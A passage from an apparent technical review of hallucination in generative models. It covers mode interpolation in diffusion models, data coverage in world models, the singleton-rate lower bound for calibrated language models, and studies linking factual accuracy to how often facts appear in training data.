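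Later experiments support the role of smoothness but show that it is not the only cause. Bhosale and colleagues made the learned score smoother on purpose, by penalizing large weights in the network, and got more hallucinations between the peaks. Giving the network less data had the same effect. They also prove a lower bound on the density $p_\theta$ that the model gives to a point at distance $\delta$ from the data-rich region:

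$$p_\theta(x)\;\ge\;C\exp\!\left(-S\delta-\tfrac{L}{2}\delta^2\right)$$

$C$ is the model's lowest density at the edge of that region, $S$ is the largest magnitude of the learned score, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the score changes. As long as $S$ and $L$ are finite, the model must give every point nonzero density, and a smoother score (smaller $L$) raises the lower bound on that density.

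In *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026) show that mode interpolation can occur even with the exact score. They compare two common ways of generating samples from the same trained network: DDPM, which adds a little fresh noise at every step, and DDIM, which adds none. They prove that a DDIM sample first moves towards the line between its two nearest peaks. If it arrives close to the midpoint, the pull towards either peak is so weak that the process can end before the sample moves away. In DDPM, the added noise usually moves the sample off the midpoint.

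In an experiment with 25 peaks and 100,000 samples, DDIM hallucinated much more often than DDPM. Using more steps did not close the gap, but adding a few noisy steps at the end of DDIM helped. Fewer than 0.01% of samples landed away from both the peaks and the lines between pairs of peaks, so almost all the errors were between known points rather than beyond them.

### Repeated shapes and extra fingers

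Aithal and colleagues then moved on to simple pictures, since real images are not single numbers. Each picture had three columns, the first for a triangle, the second for a square and the third for a pentagon. Each shape appeared with a probability of one half and never more than once. After training on 5,000 such pictures, the model put two of the same shape in about 5% of the pictures it generated.

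The model drew two solid squares, whereas averaging the pixels of a picture with a high square and one with a low square would have given two faint ones. Aithal and colleagues argue that the interpolation happened in the network's internal representation. They plotted the values in its middle layer, and the pictures with two squares fell between those with one square at the top and those with one at the bottom. The plot is suggestive, but it reduced many dimensions to two, which can distort distances.

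They then trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background. It drew some hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight. The photographs were clear and showed whole hands, so these errors can't be explained by the popular theory that objects hide the fingers in training images.

The same work offers a way to catch these errors. At every step, a diffusion model's output implies a prediction of the finished picture. For good samples this prediction settles down during the later steps, while for hallucinated ones it keeps changing. A filter based on that variation gave these results:

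| Data | Hallucinated samples removed | Good samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three peaks | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 peaks | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

The case for interpolation is weaker for hands than for peaks. Nobody has identified two kinds of training photograph that a six-fingered hand lies between, and the filter's success shows only that the two problems produce a similar signal.

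*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) gives a rival account. It derives a formula for what a network that works on small neighbourhoods of pixels should draw from a given patch of noise. For the best-fitting networks on four image collections, the formula accounted for 94% to 96% of the variation in a typical picture. It also reproduced particular mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the late steps of generation, each part of the picture depends on an area less than about five pixels wide, so one part develops into a leg regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere. The patches of the finished picture each resemble training images, but the whole does not.

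This is recombination rather than averaging, but the errors are still built from familiar material. The formula accounted for less (77%) when the network also had attention layers, which link distant parts of a picture and are common in modern systems.

Kamb and Ganguli also point out that a diffusion model with the exact score of its finite training set could only reproduce training images. This is consistent with the earlier check on the three peaks, which used the score of the true distribution. A model has to depart from its training images to draw anything new, and the same departure can produce a new five-fingered hand or a six-fingered one. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) also notes that some mode interpolation produces combinations people want.

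Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, regard mode interpolation as a partial explanation. They asked people to label 128 generated hands and compared several filters. The filter based on late changes worked well, but a measure of how many independent ways the picture could vary worked better. They suggest that the model lets the number of fingers vary when it should be fixed. Steering generation away from this extra freedom cut the share of faulty hands from 29.3% to 9.0%. By their analysis, this correction also counters mode interpolation, because it pushes samples towards peaks of probability.

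### Poor coverage in world models

A world model is a network that predicts the next frames of an environment, such as a video game, from earlier frames and the player's actions. Hansen and Wang (2026) argue in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* that these models hallucinate mainly where training data are sparse. They assembled 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot control, mazes and arcade games. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 of the tasks and held back the other ten.

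In one error they found, the model was given a maze that was not in training and could put the player and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a different maze that was. An unfamiliar input led to an output that was too familiar, the reverse of the six-fingered hand. The model was extrapolating in the sense that the maze was new, but its error was to over-apply what it had learned. In other cases, the model ignored the player's action or predicted an impossible event, such as a ball in Pong jumping back into play after a point.

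Hansen and Wang devised three warning signals that need no labels. One measures how much the predicted next frame varies when the model starts from different random noise. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation with prediction quality of about 0.80 in absolute value. However, the signals measure the model's instability rather than coverage itself.

The number of training frames for a task, a cruder measure of coverage, hardly predicted hallucination. It scored 0.60 for ignored actions and 0.53 for failed predictions, where 0.5 is chance, while the three signals scored between 0.87 and 0.94. One likely reason is that some tasks have more to cover than others. A simulated pendulum looks much the same in every frame, while an Atari game may show many different scenes, so the same number of frames covers the pendulum far better.

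Changing the training data gives stronger evidence for the role of coverage. When Hansen and Wang continued training but weighted every task equally, instead of every frame, the model's predictions improved and it responded more to actions. They also collected 50 recordings for each of the ten new tasks, using different ways of choosing actions, and trained the model further on these recordings and on ten familiar tasks. The table gives the accuracy of the reconstructed frames in decibels (higher is better) and the score on the new tasks when a planner used the model to choose actions.

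| Recordings added | Frame accuracy | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.21 | 0.276 |
| No actions taken | 34.74 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 35.81 | 0.228 |
| Actions chosen to trigger a warning signal | 36.05 | 0.325 |
| Expert actions | 35.86 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 37.11 | 0.362 |
| All of these together | 37.91 | 0.390 |

Even recordings in which nobody acted fixed most of the drawing errors. But the task score was lower with those recordings than with no recordings, perhaps because they contain no examples of what actions do. The scores come from only three attempts per task, so small differences mean little, but the pattern suggests that data help with the specific things they cover. The experiments used simulated environments and a fairly small model, and they don't show how much of this applies to unrelated facts in text, such as birthdays.

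### What carries over to text

A language model cannot output something halfway between two words. If it gives "March" and "June" equal probability, it will output one of them, not a date in late April. Mode interpolation in its original form therefore has no direct counterpart in a chatbot's answer.

In *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained image generators on pictures of four handwritten digits, in which the top two always had the same sum as the bottom two. They kept 200 of the 670 combinations that fit this rule out of training. The rule held in 20.6% of the pictures from one type of network and about 90% of those from another. However, valid combinations from outside the training set made up less than 0.5% of either network's output, so the better network had mostly memorized combinations rather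 than learned to add.

They found that the networks drew each digit based mainly on its own corner of the picture. The digits were clear, not blends of a 2 and a 9. Generators trained on pictures of common English words went through a stage of arranging well-formed letters into nonsense. Lu and colleagues treat hallucination as a failure and use "extrapolation" for the success, a valid picture that was not in the training set. Bhosale and colleagues call this generalization.

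Smoothing across similar questions could still affect a language model. Suppose two people's names differ only in a middle initial, and one was born on 3 March and the other on 17 June. The correct answer changes abruptly with that one letter. A network that responds too smoothly to the name would give some probability to both dates for either person. It would then sometimes give one person the other's birthday, and that answer would look normal on its own.

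The model could also mix the two dates. If it chose the day and the month independently, with even odds for each, half of its answers would be "3 June" or "17 March", which are nobody's birthday in this example. Language models choose each token based on the earlier ones, so they can avoid such mixtures, but only if they have learned which day goes with which month.

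## Why facts seen once in training produce errors without any change of distribution

A language model trained only on true text, and asked only the kinds of question that text covers, can still be bound to make mistakes. Kalai and Vempala proved this for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). The minimum error rate is close to the share of training facts that appear exactly once. Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to models that answer questions and can abstain, and a later version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

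The proof assumes that the world does not change, that every training statement is true, and that test questions come from the same distribution as training questions. Any remaining errors therefore cannot be due to distribution shift.

### Using a generator as a judge

Kalai and colleagues compare two tasks, generating a valid statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. They prove that a model that does badly at judging must also make errors when generating.

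Let $V$ be the set of valid statements and $E$ the set of plausible errors, with sizes $|V|$ and $|E|$. Let $p$ be the training distribution, which gives errors zero probability, and let $\hat p$ be the model. In the judging test, half of the statements are valid ones drawn from $p$, and the other half are errors picked at random from $E$. Any language model can classify these statements by labelling a statement valid if its probability under the model is above $1/|E|$, and an error otherwise. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") be the share of test statements that the model misclassifies, and $\mathrm{err}$ the probability that it generates an error.

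1. Some errors pass as valid. Each has a model probability above $1/|E|$ but makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the judging error.
2. Some valid statements fail the test because the model gives them too little probability. If $B$ is the set of all statements at or below the threshold, these valid ones have a total training probability of $p(B)$ and add half of that to the judging error.
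3. A calibrated model gives $B$ about as much probability as the training distribution does. If the two differ by $\delta$, the model gives $B$ at least $p(B)-\delta$.
4. The valid statements in $B$ can account for little of this probability, because there are at most $|V|$ of them and each has at most $1/|E|$. The rest must belong to errors.

Adding these together gives

$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

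The simplest case is one person whose birthday the training text never mentions. Suppose the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date's probability is 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error. This is correct for the 364 wrong dates but incorrect for the true one, which makes up half the test, so $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}=1/2$. Since $\delta$ is zero, the inequality gives an error rate of at least $1-1/364$, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73% to two decimal places.

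### Why pretraining keeps the calibration term small

A model can avoid the bound only if $\delta$ is large. One can estimate $\delta$ by comparing a set of training statements with a set of the model's own statements, to see what share of each the model gives a probability above the threshold. Kalai and colleagues liken this to checking a weather forecaster. If it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, the forecasts are calibrated, even if they are not very informative.

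Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero. Suppose we multiply the probability of every statement above the threshold by a factor $s$, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. The slope of the training loss with respect to $s$, measured at $s=1$, has magnitude $\delta$. If $\delta$ is not zero, training can therefore lower the loss through a small change in $s$, provided the model is flexible enough to make that change. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit the argument, since the model was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

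### Arbitrary facts, singletons and missing mass

We can calculate a number from the inequality only if we know how often judging fails. Kalai and colleagues work this out for arbitrary facts, which they define as facts where the right answer to each question is chosen at random from a list of possible answers, independently of the answers to all other questions. Birthdays are nearly arbitrary, since knowing a thousand of them does not help with the next. Kalai and Vempala contrast arbitrary facts with systematic ones, such as 572 < 120523, which a model can work out from a rule. They find no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong.

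A singleton is a fact that appears exactly once in the training data. If there are $N$ training statements and $|S|$ singletons, the singleton rate is

$$\mathrm{sr}=\frac{|S|}{N}$$

The singleton rate estimates the missing mass, which is the probability that the next statement from the same source will contain a fact that the training data lack. This is called the Good-Turing estimate because I. J. Good published it in 1953 and the idea goes back to Alan Turing. If we take one statement out of the training data at random, its fact will be absent from the others exactly when the statement is a singleton. The singleton rate is therefore the chance that a statement's fact is absent from the other $N-1$ statements, which is nearly the same as the chance that a new statement's fact is absent from all $N$. On average, the two differ by at most $1/N$.

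The singleton rate is a share of statements, not of people. Suppose 20 million of 100 million birthday statements are singletons, and the other 80 million are about one million celebrities, each mentioned 80 times. The singleton rate is 20%, but 20 million of the 21 million people, or about 95%, appear only once.

### The birthday example

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that any learning method satisfies the following bound with a probability of at least 99%:

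$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;\mathrm{sr}-\frac{2}{|E|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

Here $|E|$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. With $N=10^8$ statements and a singleton rate of 20%, the second term is 0.5 percentage points and the third is 1.5. The error rate is therefore at least 18.0%, minus any miscalibration.

The theorem also has an upper half. Some perfectly calibrated learner will, with the same 99% probability, have an error rate of at most $\mathrm{sr}-\mathrm{sr}/(|E|+1)+13/\sqrt N$. If the singleton rate stays at 20%, the two halves give these results:

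| Training statements | Minimum error rate for any calibrated model | Maximum error rate for the learner in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | no guarantee | 24.1% |
| 10⁶ | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 10⁸ | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10¹⁰ | 19.3% | 20.0% |

With a million statements, the minimum falls to about 8% because the third term, a safety margin for chance variation in the sample, grows to 11.8 points. Below about 330,000 statements, the margin exceeds the full 20%, and the theorem no longer guarantees a minimum error rate. This does not mean that a smaller training set produces fewer errors.

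Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, summarize the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in training, pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The proof allows all of these errors to be about people who never appeared in training. The learner in the upper half of the theorem memorizes every birthday it has seen, including those it saw only once. When a question is about someone new, it abstains as often as the training text does and otherwise picks a date at random. All its errors are therefore about new people, and the share of birthdays seen once serves only to indicate how common such people are.

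The theorem's lower bound rests on the same idea. The training data contains no information about an unseen person's birthday, so the mathematics would be the same if someone picked that date at random after training, and no learner can beat chance on such a date. A real network may also fail to retain facts it saw only once, which would add to the errors the theorem guarantees.

### Experiments that change the singleton rate

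The theorem gives a minimum, and experiments can show how real training compares with it. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained models on data in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. ("Monofact" is another word for singleton.)

Their simplest models were bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. They trained these on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose in a nearly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem allows the hallucination rate to be lower than the singleton rate because it subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

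The false records were also recombinations of true ones. A bigram model gets its probabilities by counting neighbouring pairs, so it can only chain together pairs that it has seen. It might correctly pair an actor with a co-star, for example, and then name a film that the co-star made without that actor. The singleton rate predicted how often these models made such errors.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four small transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, on made-up biographies with singleton rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. Lower singleton rates again led to fewer hallucinations and faster learning. However, the number of training examples stayed the same, so a lower singleton rate also meant fewer different facts to learn, and either change or both could explain the improvement. Miao and Kearns also report that the size of the relationship varied a good deal between types of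 model and data, so they treat the theorem as a guide to the direction of the effect.

Researchers also tested whether deliberately making a model less calibrated would reduce hallucination, as the theorem permits. Late in training, they repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times. In the T5-Small model, with a singleton rate of 27.65%, this cut hallucination by roughly 40%. The model's error rate when completing particular facts, such as a named person's birthday, stayed roughly the same after the change. Under ordinary training that rate kept slowly falling, so the intervention sacrificed some accuracy on these completions.

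The result depended heavily on the type of model. In two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots, repeating examples late in training increased hallucination. Repeating them early reduced it, but only by 8% to 10%.

The 40% reduction also applies only to free generation, in which the model writes biographies without being given a subject. Miao and Kearns warn that a model that has become overconfident about a few biographies can lower its hallucination rate by producing those biographies more often. A reduction achieved this way would not help a user who asks about somebody else.

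### The trade-off between validity and breadth

Another group of proofs deals with this narrowing directly, without counting rare facts. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, define a language as any infinite set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English or all the true statements about some subject. An algorithm has a list of candidate languages, one of which is the real one. An opponent reveals only strings from the real language, one at a time, and gives no feedback on the algorithm's output. The algorithm succeeds if, from some point on, it produces only new strings that belong to the real language.

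In 1967 Mark Gold proved that, in general, no algorithm can work out which candidate language is the real one. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can still always generate valid strings, for any list of candidates that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. One of their examples has two candidates, the set of all strings and the set of strings with even length. After receiving a thousand even-length strings, the algorithm still can't determine which language is real, but it can output another even-length string because that string belongs to both.

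Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm also works by restricting what it chooses from. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes it as keeping a chain of candidate languages that fit the data so far, each contained in the one before, and picking a new string from the smallest it has reached. Early on, that candidate can be too broad, so the algorithm can produce invalid strings, which they compare to hallucination. Later its output is valid but may come from an ever smaller part of the language. They compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a few kinds of output.

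Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether any algorithm could avoid this trade-off. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved that for most interesting lists of candidates, no model that generates text token by token can avoid it. To do so, the model's possible outputs would eventually have to match the unseen strings of the real language exactly, with none missing and none invalid. Their proof also uses the generator to classify strings. If such a model existed, one could test whether it could output any given string and use the answers to identify the real language, which earlier proofs showed is impossible for these lists.

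Allowing the model to miss a finite number of valid strings does not help, at least if its set of possible outputs eventually stops changing. But if the model is also shown invalid strings, labeled as invalid, it can learn to generate every valid string and no invalid ones. This holds for any countable collection of candidate languages, where a language is a set of valid strings. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as a sign that feedback after pretraining, which marks some outputs as wrong, can reduce hallucination without narrowing the model's output.

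These proofs set a strict standard. A single invalid string counts as a failure even if the model would produce it only once in a billion attempts, so the proofs don't give an error rate for a chatbot. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for every rate of hallucination, there is a collection of languages from which an algorithm can generate at that rate but no lower. It is still an open question when a higher rate of hallucination allows more breadth.

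### Which explanation can claim the result

The singleton theorem counts against extrapolation as a general explanation, if extrapolation means handling a different kind of input from those in training. In the theorem, the training and test questions come from the same distribution, and a calibrated model still makes errors. The proofs about breadth also use a single language throughout.

The theorem guarantees errors about facts that lie in the distribution's support but are missing from the training sample. If extrapolation means answering beyond the sample, this is strong evidence for the extrapolation explanation.

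Supporters of interpolation can also claim the result if they define interpolation as over-applying a pattern. The model has learned from other people's birthdays that the answer to a birthday question is a date, and it applies this pattern to a person whose birthday the pattern does not determine. But the theorem holds whether the model picks a date at random or copies the birthday of someone with a similar name, so it gives no evidence for or against the narrower prediction that wrong answers resemble well-known facts. Blending did produce the errors of Miao and Kearns's bigram models, but a model that uses only the previous item can do little except blend.

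### Errors that the theorem does not cover

The theorem applies to calibrated models, which in practice are models that have only been pretrained. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that looked up answers from a fixed set and abstained on everything else would never hallucinate, though it would be badly calibrated as a model of human text. Post-training can also make a chatbot less calibrated, so the 18% minimum does not carry over to a finished product. Whether the chatbot guesses or abstains depends partly on how its developers score it.

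Some familiar hallucinations involve facts that are not rare. Country capitals appear many times in training text, and models rarely get them wrong, as the singleton argument would suggest. Books and articles usually appear several times too, because they are listed in many places, yet chatbots have often invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the cause may be limited capacity, since a model must store those references in its weights along with everything else it learns. This explanation is close to Chiang's picture of lossy compression, and it means interpolation may cause some errors where the missing-mass argument would lead us to expect few. Kalai and Vempala also caution that real facts overlap and real documents contain many of them, which could make the true minimum hallucination rate lower than their estimate.

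The judging argument also covers models that are too crude for their task. A trigram model chooses each word using only the previous two. The openings "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model has to treat them alike. If the two openings are equally common and the only possible endings are "her mind" and "his mind", the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. This error comes from treating two different cases as the same, which is much closer to over-application than to a gap in the data.

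Kalai and colleagues also attribute errors to false statements in the training text, problems too hard for any computer to solve in practice, and distribution shift. Their example of distribution shift is the question "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", which may be rare in training text and lead some models to a wrong answer. Kalai and Vempala give a more extreme case, a prompt asking for the names of the "15 Elves of San Salami". No true answer exists, as with the request for a biography of someone who never lived.

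It can be hard to tell which of these causes is at work. Asked how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably. Assuming the two models had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues conclude that V3's weakness as a model is probably a bigger factor in the error than distribution shift from an unusual question.

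## How accuracy depends on how often a fact appears in training

The theorem of Kalai and colleagues guarantees errors about facts missing from the training data, but it does not establish how well a model recalls facts that the data contain. If errors began where the training data ends, accuracy would be poor for facts with no documents, rise sharply with the first document, and stay fairly flat after the first few. If errors depend on how densely the data cover a fact, accuracy should keep rising from ten documents to ten thousand.

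### Counting the documents behind each question

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, took thousands of trivia questions and counted the training documents that mention both the subject of each question and its answer. For a question about the city where Dante was born, these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. To find them, the researchers ran an entity linker, a program that matches names in a text to entries in a database, over 2.1 terabytes of training text.

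"Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge" tested two families of models with public training data, GPT-Neo and BLOOM. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when the training data contained around ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when it contained 10,000. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, this model was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy also rose with model size, but slowly.

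The number of documents that mentioned both a question's subject and its answer predicted accuracy. When fewer than five documents mentioned both, the number that mentioned only one of them did not predict accuracy. A person's name can therefore appear many times in training without the model learning a particular fact about that person.

Questions about rare facts might be harder. To check, Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well human annotators had answered some of the same questions when given the relevant Wikipedia text. The annotators did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, so those questions were not unusually confusing. But the annotators only had to find the answer on a page, so their success does not show that rare facts are as easy to learn as common ones.

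A retraining experiment gives better evidence, because it compares accuracy on the same questions with and without the relevant documents in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web text. They took 100 questions from each range of document counts, deleted all the documents relevant to those questions (about 30% of the collection), and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, but the two models did about equally badly on questions that had few.

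### Page views as a stand-in for coverage

Most developers do not publish their training data, so researchers often use a substitute for document counts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions drawn from the public database Wikidata. The questions cover 16 kinds of fact, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. Each question's popularity score is the number of monthly views of its subject's Wikipedia page.

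Across ten models, accuracy rose with the subject's popularity for almost every kind of fact. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly but only 19% of the 4,000 least popular ones. GPT-Neo models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16% on those 4,000. The larger models' advantage therefore came mostly from popular subjects.

Even these low scores include some lucky guesses. A person's name often suggests a nationality, and models asked for the colour of something tended to answer "red". On questions about which country something is in, accuracy was high and hardly changed with popularity. Such guesses raise scores for rare facts, so the curve of accuracy against popularity looks flatter than it would for memory alone.

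Page views are also an imperfect measure of coverage, because they show only how many people read about a subject. A famous actor's page may have millions of views even though very few documents name the actor's primary school.

### Newer models and better counts

In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) counted mentions more carefully than earlier researchers. They trained small models on English Wikipedia after labelling every mention of a person, place or thing that their software could identify. Ordinary text search misses many of these mentions, because an article about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, may call them "Buffalo" or "the team". Adding alternative names to the search brings in irrelevant passages, since "Buffalo" can also mean the city. As few as 27% of the passages found this way were relevant, compared with more than 97% of those found using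 the labels.

With these better counts, frequency still mattered a great deal. Their best model answered 66% of PopQA questions correctly when the subject and answer often appeared together, but only 7.4% of questions overall. The models also learned facts better when the text used a subject's name than when it used a pronoun or description, so even an accurate count can give the same weight to mentions that are not equally useful for learning. *Facts in Stats* (2025) also reports that a model needs to see a fact in varied wording, since repeating one sentence pattern is not enough.

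*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. The correlation between the logarithm of the number of documents containing a fact and the model's chance of recalling it was 0.93. But the model also recalled some facts that rarely appeared in the language of the question, mostly because they appeared often in English. Counting a fact's appearances in only one language can therefore miss training data that helps the model recall it.

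Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, tested more recent models. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then scored each reference from 0 to 1 on whether it was real, accurate and relevant. They estimated coverage from the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research. For 16 models of known size, this formula explained 60% of the variation in scores:

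$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad z=1.48\log_{10}P+0.46\log_{10}S-5.19$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $S$ is the number of works on the topic. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the formula gives a score of 0.58 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.15 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32.

Models have become more accurate since BLOOM, but they still do worse on rare topics. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best of the 38 models, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Larger models also recall less-cited papers. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B named had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

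The weakest models often reused familiar material. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine political science references, eight of them to the same book, Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years. Qwen3 8B cited an author named Smith on all 24 topics. These errors look like over-application, even though they come from models that know little about the topics.

### A cliff or a slope?

In most of these results, accuracy rises gradually with the number of relevant training documents. BLOOM's accuracy kept rising from ten documents to 10,000. The retraining experiment is also evidence against a sharp jump in accuracy between no documents and a few. If a few documents were enough to learn a fact, deleting them should have turned many right answers into wrong ones, but for rare facts it made little difference.

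Noise in the document counts could make a sudden drop in accuracy look gradual. When Kandpal and colleagues checked one document for each of 300 questions, only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. They also discarded questions with no matching documents, because most of those zeros were probably linking errors. Their curve therefore leaves out zero, where a sudden drop would be easiest to see.

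A rough calculation suggests that noise alone cannot explain the slope. Suppose that a model needs only one document that states the answer, and that each counted document has an independent one-in-three chance of doing so. With ten counted documents, the chance that at least one states the answer is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^{10}\approx 98\%$$

The curve would then be almost flat beyond ten documents, but BLOOM's accuracy more than doubled after that point. The errors may not be independent, because for some questions all the matching documents could be irrelevant. Such questions would lower the whole curve, but they would make accuracy rise with the count only if they were less common at higher counts.

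*LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing zero training documents with one. It tested three sizes of OLMo 2, a later model with public training data, on multiple-choice questions where random guessing would score 25%. The questions were about things whose names appeared exactly once in the training data, common things, or events after the training data ended. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

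| Model | Events after training | Name appeared once | Common name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 33–34 | 54 | 87 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 36–38 | 61 | 88 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 44 | 68 | 92 |

Accuracy is about 20 to 25 percentage points higher in the second group than in the first, and the gap between the second and third is at least as large. This suggests that a single exposure helps, at least when the model only has to recognize the right answer. But the first gap is probably exaggerated. Ye and colleagues removed any question about later events that one of the models had answered correctly without the multiple-choice options, which lowered the scores in the first column. Their exact text search could also miss other names for the same thing, so some items in the second column may have appeared more than once. The gap remained when they put the removed questions back, although its size varied.

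Controlled training shows that accuracy can rise abruptly at a frequency well above zero. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented biographies mixed with ordinary web text. When the biographies made up 30% of the mixture, a model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts. At 40%, it recalled about 80%. A model with 70 million parameters still recalled almost nothing after seeing each biography about 3,000 times, because the biographies made up only 20% of its training text.

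Gu and colleagues explain the cliff by limited capacity. Training favours whatever reduces the loss most for the space it takes up in the weights. If a fact is too rare, that space is better spent on patterns in the web text, so the model does not learn the fact even if it has room for it. For a model of size $M$, they derive the minimum frequency at which it learns a fact:

$$f_{\text{min}}\propto\frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

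The exponent $\alpha$ describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. The exponent predicted for the whole expression from measurements of that loss was 1.28, and the biographies gave 1.15. The share of training text about a fact matters here, not just the number of times the model has seen it.

In another experiment, the researchers removed half of a set of real Wikipedia biographies from the training data but kept the total amount of biographical text the same. The model then saw each remaining biography more often, and it learned about four times as many facts. If the model's knowledge were limited mainly by which people the training data covered, removing half of them should have reduced what it knew.

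Average accuracy can rise smoothly even if a model learns each fact suddenly. Facts vary in how hard they are to learn, and Gu and colleagues note that mixing different kinds of fact could hide the sudden change. Suppose a model learns each fact all at once, but the number of documents it needs varies from ten to 100,000, with equal numbers of facts in each tenfold range. Average accuracy would then rise by 25 percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents per fact.

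Smith and colleagues offer a related explanation, in which a model stores more facts than it has separate directions to represent them, so the facts interfere with one another. The model can recall a fact when its signal is stronger than the interference, and facts that appear more often in training have stronger signals. This explanation is closer to interpolation than to extrapolation, because the errors come from other facts the model has learned. Smith and colleagues caution that their data fit this explanation but do not rule out others.

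New facts are also harder to add when the subject is rare. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), models that continued training on updated documents first learned and then partly forgot facts about frequently mentioned subjects, but learned little or nothing about rare ones. A simple division between seen and unseen facts doesn't easily explain this, since the training documents covered both kinds of subject.

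### Wrong answers about facts in the training data

Besides counting how often models fail, researchers can search the training data for the source of particular false answers. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) did this for several kinds of hallucination in *HALoGEN*. They call an error Type A if the correct fact was in the training data, Type B if the data contained the false statement or a true one that the model took out of context, and Type C if the data contained neither the correct fact nor the false statement. One answer can be both Type A and Type B, as when the data contains both a correct birthplace and a conspiracy theory about it.

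They traced errors separately for each task, so there is no overall percentage for each error type. For code, they looked at cases where a model imported a software package that does not exist. Between 38% and 72% of these invented package names, depending on the model, appeared in the text they searched, which makes them Type B errors. Only OLMo's training data was public, so for the other seven models they searched collections that the developers might have used or that resembled the real data.

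Many of those names were correct where they first appeared. Some belonged to a private file within one project, and others to a package that had since been withdrawn or to a different programming language. The model over-applied these real names by using them in the wrong place.

When models gave senators the wrong university, the correct one was often in the text searched, so these were commonly Type A errors. But the questions were somewhat misleading, because they asked whether any senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college when the right answer was always no. A model might know where each senator studied and still answer as if such a senator existed.

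A third task used questions about meetings between historical figures who could not have met, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. The names in each pair rarely appeared in the same document, so the model was seldom repeating a false story from its training text. These errors fit extrapolation better than the package errors do, because the model made up events that its data did not describe.

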